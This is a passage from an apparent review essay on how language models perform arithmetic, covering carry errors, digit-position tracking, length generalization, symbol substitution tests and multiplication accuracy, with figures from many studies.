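| Kind of sum | Example | Forecast | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
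| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50 | 71 | 86 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50 | 77 | 81 | 100 |

For Mistral and Gemma, the hypothesis correctly predicts which sums are hard. Carrying itself is easy for both models. They have trouble only when the tens digits add up to 9, even in sums with no carry, such as 256 + 142, which most people would find easy. Someone who knew only that models are "bad at carrying" would not have predicted this.

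The forecast of how often they fail is less accurate. A model with no information about the units digits couldn't tell the sums in the last two rows apart, so its scores on them should add up to about 100. For example, if it guessed "carry" 77% of the time, it would get 77% in the last row and 23% in the row above. The scores add up to 148 for Mistral and 167 for Gemma, so both models must get some information from the units column. The probe results also suggest this, since up to 24% is low but above chance.

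The later version of the paper compares the models' overall accuracy on the first digit of 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%, or 94.6% with one solved example in the prompt. The corresponding scores were 94.0% and 96.2% for Mistral-7B, and 98.8% and 99.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues describe their hypothesis as an upper bound on performance, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds both their figure of 97.4% and the 95.5% that a model with strictly one digit of lookahead could reach by guessing optimally.

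This is awkward because the paper's causal evidence also comes from Gemma-2-9B. The paper tests the same group's earlier suggestion that this model's tens circuit checks for a carry. The test copies the tens circuit's activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where nothing carries. If the suggestion is right, the first digit of the second answer should change from 5 to 6. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the model uses the next digit position when it produces a digit. It doesn't rule out the use of positions further ahead, and the model's accuracy suggests that it sometimes uses them.

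When the models have more numbers to add, the first-digit accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma-2 models falls roughly as forecast, then drops below the forecast at around eight numbers. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that this is because the training data contained few sums that long. Accuracy on whole answers is lower still, because later digits can also be wrong. In the early version of the paper, Mistral got 93% of answers entirely right with two numbers, 65% with three and 42% with four.

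However, when several numbers are added, one outcome of an uncertain carry can be much more likely than the other, while the curve treats them as equally likely. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers add up to 29. Any carry from the units will bring the total to at least 30, and four random digits add up to at least 10 about 93% of the time, so a model should predict that the total will reach 30. If the tens add up to 27, the units would have to add up to at least 30, which happens only 2% of the time. Predicting the more likely outcome in every case would get about 95% of first digits right with four numbers, against 85% for guessing at random when the carry is uncertain. A short lookahead alone therefore wouldn't lower accuracy as far as the published curve. The models would also have to guess badly, or make other mistakes that lower accuracy by about the same amount.

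### The same sum in larger pieces

Llama-3-8B has no trouble with any of the five kinds of sum because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token and so doesn't need to look ahead to later digits. Probes of the model could read all three digits of the answer.

The problem returned with six-digit numbers, which Llama-3 splits into two tokens of three digits each. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write "223" before it writes "016". The carry that turns 222 into 223 starts in the tens column and passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply on sums of this kind, but stayed high when the carry came directly from the hundreds column, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156. The larger Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern.

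We need to know both the heuristic and the tokenizer to predict an error. A sum like 248 + 352 is risky for a model that generates one digit at a time but safe for one that generates three at once, even though both may look one digit ahead.

This is about as good as current forecasts from a heuristic get. The researchers formed a hypothesis by looking inside the models, used it to list the hard cases, and found most of the errors among them. The hypothesis also explains some of the wrong answers. When a model starts 246 + 155 with a 3 instead of a 4, it tends to go on to 391, which is closer to the true answer of 401 than 301 is. When it starts 256 + 142 with a 4, it tends to write 400, which is close to the true answer of 398.

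But this case gives little support to the idea that narrow rules fail because inputs are unfamiliar. Tens digits add up to 9 in one sum out of ten, so such sums must have been common in training. The models fail because the first digit depends on information that they use poorly when writing that digit. The lookahead also covers every sum, so it isn't a narrow rule of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued.

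Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that fine-tuning on addition produces a new mechanism to handle the complex cases, but it still has difficulty with longer numbers.

### Swapping the numbers

A procedure like column addition gives the same result for 351 + 248 as for 248 + 351, but an ensemble of heuristics might not, because some neurons in Llama3-8B respond only to the first number and others only to the second. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50,000 pairs of sums, with numbers of up to 20 digits, and counted the pairs in which a model got one order right and the other wrong.

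In the loosest version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B did this in 13,324 pairs, or 27%. Yan and colleagues take results like this as evidence that models match patterns and have not learned the rule. But this model got only 43% of the sums right. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.43 × 0.57 of the pairs, or about 25%, and do the reverse in another 25%. Most of the 27% could therefore come from random mistakes rather than sensitivity to order.

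A stricter test better separates random slips from real effects of order. Yan and colleagues ran each sum ten times, with some randomness in how the model picked its tokens, and counted only the pairs of numbers that it added correctly all ten times in one order and incorrectly all ten times in the other. Llama-3.1-8B had 6 such pairs out of 50,000. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger and more accurate model, had 1,771, or 3.5%. Random slips would almost never produce this pattern, so order does affect the larger model's answers in a small share of sums. Yan and colleagues did not look inside the models, and nobody appears to have used a list of heuristic neurons to predict which pairs would show this pattern.

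### Replacing the digits with letters

In their best-known test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 248 + 352 = 600 becomes ahr + iva = euu. The prompt contained the full addition table for the ten letters, instructions for adding column by column with carries, and two worked examples. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

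| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 99.2 | 56.0 |

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The paper's abstract overstates the collapse by putting accuracy with symbols at 7.5% or less, when several models scored higher.

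Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned an abstract rule of addition. The drop is large, but either heuristics or a general algorithm could produce it, because both can depend on receiving numbers in a familiar form. A neuron that responds to the token "248" will not respond to "ahr". A mechanism that turns number tokens into positions on dials would also fail on "ahr", and so would a flawless column adder that takes digits as input, even though column addition is a general algorithm.

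Here the models instead had to follow a written procedure with an unfamiliar table. Some could do this with short numbers. Qwen2.5-7B got between 29% and 55% of letter sums right for numbers of one to three digits (the paper's appendix gives both figures), but only 0.58% over the whole set, where most of the numbers are much longer. Errors compound over many steps. A model that handled each column correctly 85% of the time would complete a fifteen-column sum without a mistake only 9% of the time. A model with a total score of 7.5% could therefore still be fairly good at the individual steps.

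Yan and colleagues tried to measure the steps directly by having another language model grade the written working. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added its columns correctly in only 82% of ordinary sums, although 99.8% of its answers were right. The grader is not much help, because it found faults in the working for so many correct answers.

Models that write out long reasoning before answering generally did better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model further trained on such reasoning, scored 27% with letters, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 4%, although the DeepSeek model was slightly worse with digits. This suggests that some of the failures come from trouble carrying out the procedure rather than from lacking it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from 9% to 11% with its thinking mode on.

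In one experiment, researchers gave familiar digits new meanings, for instance by swapping 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B then got 1.3% of the shortest sums right, compared with 55% when the symbols were letters. A familiar digit with a new meaning seems to trigger the model's usual arithmetic, which interferes with the task. People would struggle too, though probably less on two-digit sums.

The other result comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. When Yan and colleagues trained it on ordinary sums, its accuracy with digits rose from 83% to 97% and its accuracy with letters fell to zero. When they trained it on letter sums instead, its accuracy was 31% with letters and fell to zero with digits. Some of this may be a matter of format, if the retrained model answers ordinary sums in letters. But if the model used one procedure to add in both notations, training in one should help with the other, so what it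 learned seems to be tied to the symbols it was trained on.

The letter test is decent evidence that a model's arithmetic depends on how the numbers are written, but poor evidence about whether its mechanism for ordinary digits is made of narrow rules. We also can't use it to predict which ordinary sums will fail.

### Withholding digits from training

None of these experiments controls what the model saw in training. Such control is nearly impossible for a large language model, because it is hard to check which of the roughly one million sums of two three-digit numbers appear in its training text. The direct way to test unseen combinations is to train a small model without some of them.

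Suppose we train a model on three-digit sums, leaving out every sum with 7 + 8 in the tens column but keeping sums with 7 + 8 in the units column. How the model does on the missing sums should depend on its mechanism. A model that applies a single learned addition table to every column will have no trouble with them. A model with a separate circuit for each column will have no entry for 7 + 8 in its tens circuit and should fail. An ensemble that also has rules for ranges and remainders might get some of them right, because those rules cut across the columns.

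No published experiment seems to have done quite this and then looked inside the model. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest, but it withholds orderings instead of digits. Its task is addition modulo n, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. For each set of numbers in the test, the training data contain one ordering, such as 3 + 5 + 6, and the test uses others, such as 6 + 3 + 5. This tests whether a model learns that order makes no difference. However, a model could pass by matching the set of numbers to its total from the training data, without being able to add a new set.

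Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small model to add and multiply binary numbers and tested it on unseen inputs. They chose binary because changing one input bit can change every output bit. For example, 0111 + 0000 is 0111, but 0111 + 0001 is 1000. A model that only blends the answers to similar training problems will therefore do badly. They report that their model did generalize, and they think it converts the tokens into internal values, computes with those and converts the result back. This counts against the idea that a network trained only to predict tokens must be limited to combinations it has seen. It is much weaker evidence about large models trained on general text, which have many other things to learn.

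### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities is a second case in which researchers can say which heuristics a model uses and what errors to expect. The safe way to tell whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer is to convert both to the same unit. Two quicker cues are that 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours the first quantity, and that a metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours the second.

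Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on comparisons of length and mass. They measured how close each comparison was by its margin, which for quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂ is

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

The margin is positive when the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is about −0.04 in base-10 logarithms. The models were accurate when the margin was large in either direction, and much less accurate as it approached zero.

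Mistakes clustering on close comparisons prove little by themselves, since any imprecise method of comparison makes most of its mistakes there. The direction in which the models lean is more informative. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other, then tested them on new comparisons of metric lengths. On close comparisons, with margins between −0.2 and 0.2, the true margin explained only 2.2% of the variation in the model's preference (R² = 0.022), while a formula using only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 76.3% (R² = 0.763).

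For comparison, the true margin would score about 0.75 if the margins were spread evenly and a model's preference flipped whenever the right answer did. So when the two quantities are close, this model's preference is only very weakly related to which one is larger.

We can therefore predict that a model relying only on which number is larger and which unit is larger will get at least one of two comparisons wrong, 110 cm with 1.2 m or 130 cm with 1.2 m. In both, the larger number is on the left and the larger unit is on the right, so the model will pick the same side as longer each time. But 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, and 130 cm is longer.

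Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal activity. They searched for parts of it that correspond to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, replaced those parts with activity from other prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as expected. It did so more reliably for these differences than for three alternatives, one of which was a pair of quantities already converted to a common scale. Intervening on the converted quantities also worked better than chance, so the models represent them to some extent but seem to rely on them less.

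These heuristics predict the model's errors on ordinary units and on numbers between 0.001 and 10,000. But the researchers found the cues by fitting formulas to 20,000 of the model's own preferences, and used the interventions afterwards to confirm them. They also studied only short, immediate answers. If a model first writes "1.2 m is 120 cm", it then compares two numbers with the same unit, and the number cue is always right in that case.

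## What happens when the numbers get longer?

Narrow rules should suffer most when the numbers get longer, because a rule for answers between 150 and 180 is useless in a twenty-digit sum. Barman and colleagues trained several pretrained models further on 50,000 addition problems each, using numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on numbers up to four digits longer. A model that had learned column addition should lose little accuracy, since the method works the same way at every length.

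The table shows the percentage of sums that each model got right, for three of the models. Scoring is by exact match, so one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Version | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
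| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The plain models read and wrote the sums as ordinary text. In the other version, the researchers added a vector to each number's tokens. The vector combined waves with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on with a signal for the number's rough size. They also trained the model's internal activity to reflect features such as each digit's position and the carries. These changes helped all three models when the numbers had one or two extra digits, but no model got much more than 10% of the sums right with three or four.

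Exact match makes any decline look steeper than per-digit accuracy does. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets 94.4% of fifteen-digit answers entirely right gets about 99.6% of single digits right. At that rate, it would still get nearly 94% of seventeen-digit answers right. To score 0.1%, it would have to get only about two in three digits right. The two extra digits alone therefore can't explain the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B. The underlying fault could still be small, because a model that always stopped writing too early would score zero even if every digit it wrote was correct.

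Barman and colleagues also checked whether the model lacked the information it needed. They trained linear probes to read last digits from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answers. In the plain version, the probes read the last digits of the two operands correctly 87% and 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With the number features, the figure for the sum rose to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy with three or four extra digits rose only from 0% to 0.1%.

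They conclude that better internal access to numerical information is not enough for a model to add longer numbers reliably. That seems right, but they ran the probes only on operands from 0 to 999, so we don't know whether a probe could still read the last digit of a sixteen-digit sum. The last digit is also the easiest, since no carry reaches it. Even with the number features, a probe for the last two digits together succeeded only 9.6% of the time.

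The plain model's result is also odd. Llama-3.2-1B writes any answer below 1,000 as a single token, so to get such a sum right it must work out the last digit before it writes the answer. Either the plain model gets many short sums wrong, or it represents the last digit in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect.

### Finding the right column

The collapse alone doesn't show that these models use heuristics. The experiment did not look for heuristic neurons in them, and a model with a flawless procedure for adding columns would also collapse if it couldn't tell which digits belong in the same column.

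Transformers, the usual kind of language model, compare tokens largely by content, so their designers usually add a position encoding, which marks where each token is in the text. One common method learns a separate vector for each position. If no training prompt was longer than 40 tokens, the vector for position 50 is untrained. Relative encodings instead mark the distance between two tokens. Rotary encodings, which are common in open models, do this by rotating each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position.

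Longer numbers also increase the distance between matching digits. If each digit is a token, the matching digits of two 20-digit numbers are 21 tokens apart, and those of two 21-digit numbers are 22 apart. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match digits 22 tokens apart.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, proposed a fix called Abacus embeddings. They wrote numbers with the units digit first and labelled each digit by its position within its number. The units digit is always labelled 1 and the tens digit 2, so digits in the same column share a label.

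If the labels always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would leave label 21 and above untrained. So during training the labels start at a random value between 1 and 100, which is the same for every number in a batch. A 20-digit number might get labels 1 to 20 in one batch and 64 to 83 in another. In the test the labels start at 1, so a 100-digit number uses only labels that the model was trained on.

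McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sums of up to 20 digits, using one graphics processor for one day. With Abacus labels, these models averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. A design that runs the same layer repeatedly reached 99.1%. The method worked on sums six times as long as those in training, compared with two and a half times for the best earlier method.

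These results strongly suggest that short sums can teach a network rules that also work on longer ones. Longer sums are a good example of inputs that are new as a whole but made of familiar parts. However, success on longer sums can also depend on luck. McLeish and colleagues describe earlier experiments that marked columns with letters, so that 576 + 361 = 937 became a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. Some of those models were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums. Others, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, got 0% on 90-digit sums.

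Barman and colleagues tried Abacus-style position labels on Qwen3-0.6B. The model with labels got 72.9% of sums right when the numbers had one or two more digits than in training, and 34.2% when they had three or four more. The plain version got 0% in both cases. The labels contain no information about carrying, so the plain model's failure must have had something to do with position.

The labels probably changed what the model learned, because accuracy on the training lengths also rose, from 76% to 92%. We therefore can't conclude that the plain model had learned to add and failed only to keep track of digit positions. The 34% accuracy on 23- and 24-digit sums is also far below what McLeish and colleagues achieved at 100 digits. They trained their networks from scratch on 20 million examples, whereas Barman and colleagues used 50,000 examples and a pretrained model. Ni's (2026) survey, *Numeracy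 in Large Language Models*, concludes that changes of this kind often can't be applied to pretrained models. The Qwen3 result suggests that they sometimes can, but with a smaller benefit.

Barman and colleagues caution that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the longer numeral and whether it can apply the addition procedure to it, and that their probes don't fully separate the two. Ni draws much the same distinction but classifies failure on longer numbers as a failure of procedure. That classification seems premature, given the gain from relabelling the digits.

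### What the wrong answers look like

A model that loses track of columns should sometimes give an answer that would be correct if one number were shifted relative to the other. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues looked for such answers in 2025 frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model except a version of Gemini that could run code lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made errors at 20 digits.

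Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of error, misalignment and carry slips, covered 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. In a carry slip, the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

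Most of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignments. GPT-5 splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, with any one or two leftover digits in a shorter token at the end, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often misaligned by exactly three places. That pattern would result from trouble with position, not from gaps in a set of rules about digit values.

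Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carry slips. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for slips like these, based on sums of ten and twelve digits. For any column, let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the digit sums of the columns to its right, starting with the nearest. The "carry potential" is

Φ = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + s₃/1,000 + …

and the carry into the column is Φ rounded down. In 248 + 351, Φ at the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so nothing carries. In 248 + 352 it is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.00, so 1 carries. A model that holds Φ as a slightly noisy quantity will confuse these two sums but will have no trouble when Φ is 0.5. In the tests, errors did pile up where Φ was close to a whole number.

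A small transformer trained only on addition showed the same pattern before its training had fully converged, so these carry errors are not unique to general-purpose language models. They could come from an approximate version of a correct procedure as easily as from a bag of heuristics.

The errors that look most like the result of heuristics come from multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products without letting them write out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

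These results suggest that the model had the product's rough size and some information about its remainder. If the last digit of a number is known, the remainder on division by 4 determines whether the tens digit is odd or even. For example, 36 and 56 both leave 0, while 26 and 46 leave 2. We would expect this pattern if rules about ranges and remainders, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, still worked but nothing determined the exact digit.

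The parity pattern also held as the products grew. On products of two three-digit numbers, accuracy fell to 26.5%, but 91% of the wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity. But in the highest columns of the longest products, most errors were off by one, which makes the parity wrong.

Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the model. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B didn't show the pattern at all, and Qwen3.5-0.8B showed it more weakly, at 69.5%, although it got more products right than the larger Qwen3.5 model. An error pattern like this may be a reason to look for heuristics in one model, but it is weak evidence about models in general.

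### Which tasks extend to new lengths?

Other researchers try to predict length generalization from the task itself. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a small programming language whose basic operations a transformer can carry out easily. The paper proposes that a transformer tends to extend a task to new lengths if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. Experiments on a range of tasks were consistent with this conjecture.

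Ordinary addition is awkward to write in such a language. The program has to work out which digits share a column, and it must compute the carries from the right before writing the leftmost digit. Marking the columns with letters solves the first problem, and writing the units digit first solves the second. Changes like these to the format, which leave the rule for adding the same, gave the researchers what they describe as the first strong length generalization on addition for transformers trained from scratch.

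*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned the idea into a theorem, using a related language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs work mainly by counting earlier tokens that meet some condition and comparing the counts. They can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but they have no general way to decide whether the number of 1s is odd. According to the theorem, an idealized learner will eventually generalize to all lengths on any task that a C-RASP program can solve.

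A transformer that can represent a solution to a task may still fail on longer inputs. In the 2024 paper's experiments, transformers generalized to longer inputs on some tasks they could in principle solve but not on others, in line with whether the task has a C-RASP program. Position encodings also matter. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers with no position encoding tend to generalize on tasks that have a plain C-RASP program, and transformers with absolute encodings tend to generalize on tasks that need a version of the language with positions. Transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks in neither group.

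*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the theory to copying a text and retrieving an item from it. The prediction for retrieval can depend on whether items repeat, so two tasks that look alike to a person may get different predictions.

However, this guarantee assumes an idealized learner that trains on longer and longer inputs without limit, and the theory gave no practical bound on how long those inputs must be or how many are needed. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) aims to supply such bounds and reports an exponential improvement on the earlier bound for two restricted forms of C-RASP. Until such bounds cover more tasks, a model can fail on a task that the theory predicts it will eventually learn, because its training inputs were too short or too few.

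This theory is a problem for heuristic explanations of the collapse because it has predicted quite well which tasks will fail at new lengths, using only the task and the position encoding, without reference to the rules inside any trained network. It also partly answers the puzzle of plus and quus, since it describes conditions under which a learner with certain biases settles on a rule that works at every length.

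### Writing out the steps

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it writes each digit. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes how researchers trained models of two to twelve layers in the standard way to multiply two four-digit numbers, and all of them scored under 1%. The researchers concluded that the models had no way to store partial results and retrieve them later. The models had trained on numbers of this length, so they failed within the training distribution.

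When a model writes down a partial result, that result becomes part of its input. A long sum then turns into a series of short ones, such as "7 + 8 + 1 = 16, write 6, carry 1". There are only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, and a large set of five-digit sums contains all of them many times. A model that memorized these 200 steps could add numbers of any length, if it always found the next column and stopped after the last one.

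*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) comes close to demonstrating this. The researchers trained networks on written-out additions of five-digit numbers and gave them a pointer-based memory tool. Two of the designs, Mamba and LSTM, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Neither is a transformer, and the tool is a real advantage because it helps the networks keep their place. But the networks learned the addition itself from the five-digit examples.

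Without such help, written steps extend a model's range less. Barman and colleagues tested this on a simpler task than addition. The model reads a list of positive and negative numbers and, after each one, outputs whether all the numbers so far are positive. They trained small transformers from scratch on lists of up to 40 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 100. Some learned to give only the answers, while others learned to first write a trace that lists, for each number, the previous answer, the current number and the new answer. For the list 4, −2, 7, the trace would be "true, 4, true; true, −2, false; false, 7, false".

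The models trained on traces stayed accurate on longer lists than the others did, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too. Barman and colleagues take this to show that a finite set of traces leaves open how the procedure continues. Token position may explain the collapse at least as well. In their format, a list of 40 numbers with its trace and answers takes up roughly 360 tokens, and a list of 100 takes up about 900. The models used fixed position signals, and more than half of the positions in the longest test never came up in training. To write the next line of the trace, a model also has to find the next number in a list hundreds of tokens back.

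Explaining the procedure to a model helps even less. When the prompt described how to scan the list, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did better on short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

Barman and colleagues also gave larger models a complete rule for column addition and asked them to write out the state after every column. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero.

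The written states show that Qwen3-32B mostly did not follow the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct set of states. Across all lengths, it updated the carry correctly in about half of the steps, which is no better than always writing the same carry. In one example, it added 55,900 and 40,560 and wrote 0 for every digit of the running answer, then finished with the correct total, 96,460. Yet at 35 digits it scored 39% with the rule, compared with 26% when it answered directly. It is unclear why a mostly wrong trace would help. These results mean we can't assume that a model computed its answer by the steps it wrote.

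### Small errors over many steps

Even a model that follows its steps will fail on long enough problems if it occasionally makes a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.99% accurate does so about 90% of the time.

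Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half. The answer is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the manageable task ten times as long.

They then tested how well the formula describes real models. Each model received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word. A model that stayed 99% accurate at each step would still have the right total after 15 words 86% of the time. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 words.

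Sinha and colleagues found one reason for the rising error rate by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later. With a fully correct record, accuracy at the hundredth step was much higher, though still lower than at the start. Models that reason at length before each answer did not show this effect of past mistakes, and they could take many more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

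Pai and Xian (2026) ran a stricter test in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. The computation took 196 steps, each depending on the one before. In the main version, software tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from step to step. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were right. If the model were 99% accurate at each step, we would expect 14% to be right, so its error rate per step in those runs was well below 1%.

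Another 71 runs on the same servers produced no code, including some that the researchers had aborted during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20%. Some of the mistakes were not independent. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47 of 64, and all seven failed.

Compounding errors would affect even a model that had learned addition perfectly. But they produce a smooth decline, with no special drop just beyond the longest training examples. Barman and colleagues accept that a model which follows the rule might get gradually worse because of limits on memory or precision, and they treat a sudden collapse as the sign that a model never learned the rule.

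The carry slips of frontier models look more like the smooth kind. Bie and colleagues found that they roughly fit a constant chance of error at each risky column, one whose digits add up to 9 or 10. About one column in five is risky, so a 100-digit sum has around 20. With a 2% chance of a slip at each, a model would make no slips about 67% of the time. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B, and several models were less likely to slip at the last risky column than a constant chance predicts. We don't know the longest sums in these models' training text, so a boundary like the one in the small models would be hard to recognize.

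### Long arithmetic in frontier models

The length of the numbers that current models can handle depends heavily on whether they can reason in writing first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models' performance with reasoning off or at the minimum to their performance with reasoning at the maximum. An answer counts as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right.

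| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

GPT-5's score on multiplication rises from 14% to 98% when a change of setting lets it write out its reasoning. This matters for whether heuristics imply brittleness, because the evidence for heuristics in Llama3-8B comes from answers the model produces in a single step. Whatever rules GPT-5 uses within a single step evidently do not determine how long a product it can compute when it can write out its work. Written reasoning does not guarantee a large improvement, however, since the gain is much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

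Multiplication is harder than addition because the work grows faster as the numbers get longer. Doubling the length of two numbers doubles the number of columns to add but quadruples the number of digit pairs to multiply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four digits. All of them failed at 15-digit multiplication, although they could still add large numbers.

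*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates the length of the numbers from the amount of work by varying how many digits are zero. It measures the work, C, as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros have C = 10 × 10 = 100, while 50,000 × 30,000 has C = 10 × 2 = 20. Accuracy fell sharply as C grew and was often close to zero above 100. C also explained more than half of the variation in performance across models and across text, images and audio. If unfamiliar length were the main obstacle, the zeros should have made much less difference.

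The most recent result comes from an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), which asked models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers, five times each. In May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right.

That comparison overstates the progress, because the software had rounded the expected answer to the nine-digit problem in the 2025 test. A correct answer would have been marked wrong, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models. The problem was also 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a well-known curiosity whose product may have appeared in the models' training text. The perfect scores show that the best models of mid-2026 can get some products of this size right, but a reliable accuracy figure would require testing many random pairs at each length.

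## Does rewording a problem or a fact break the mechanism?

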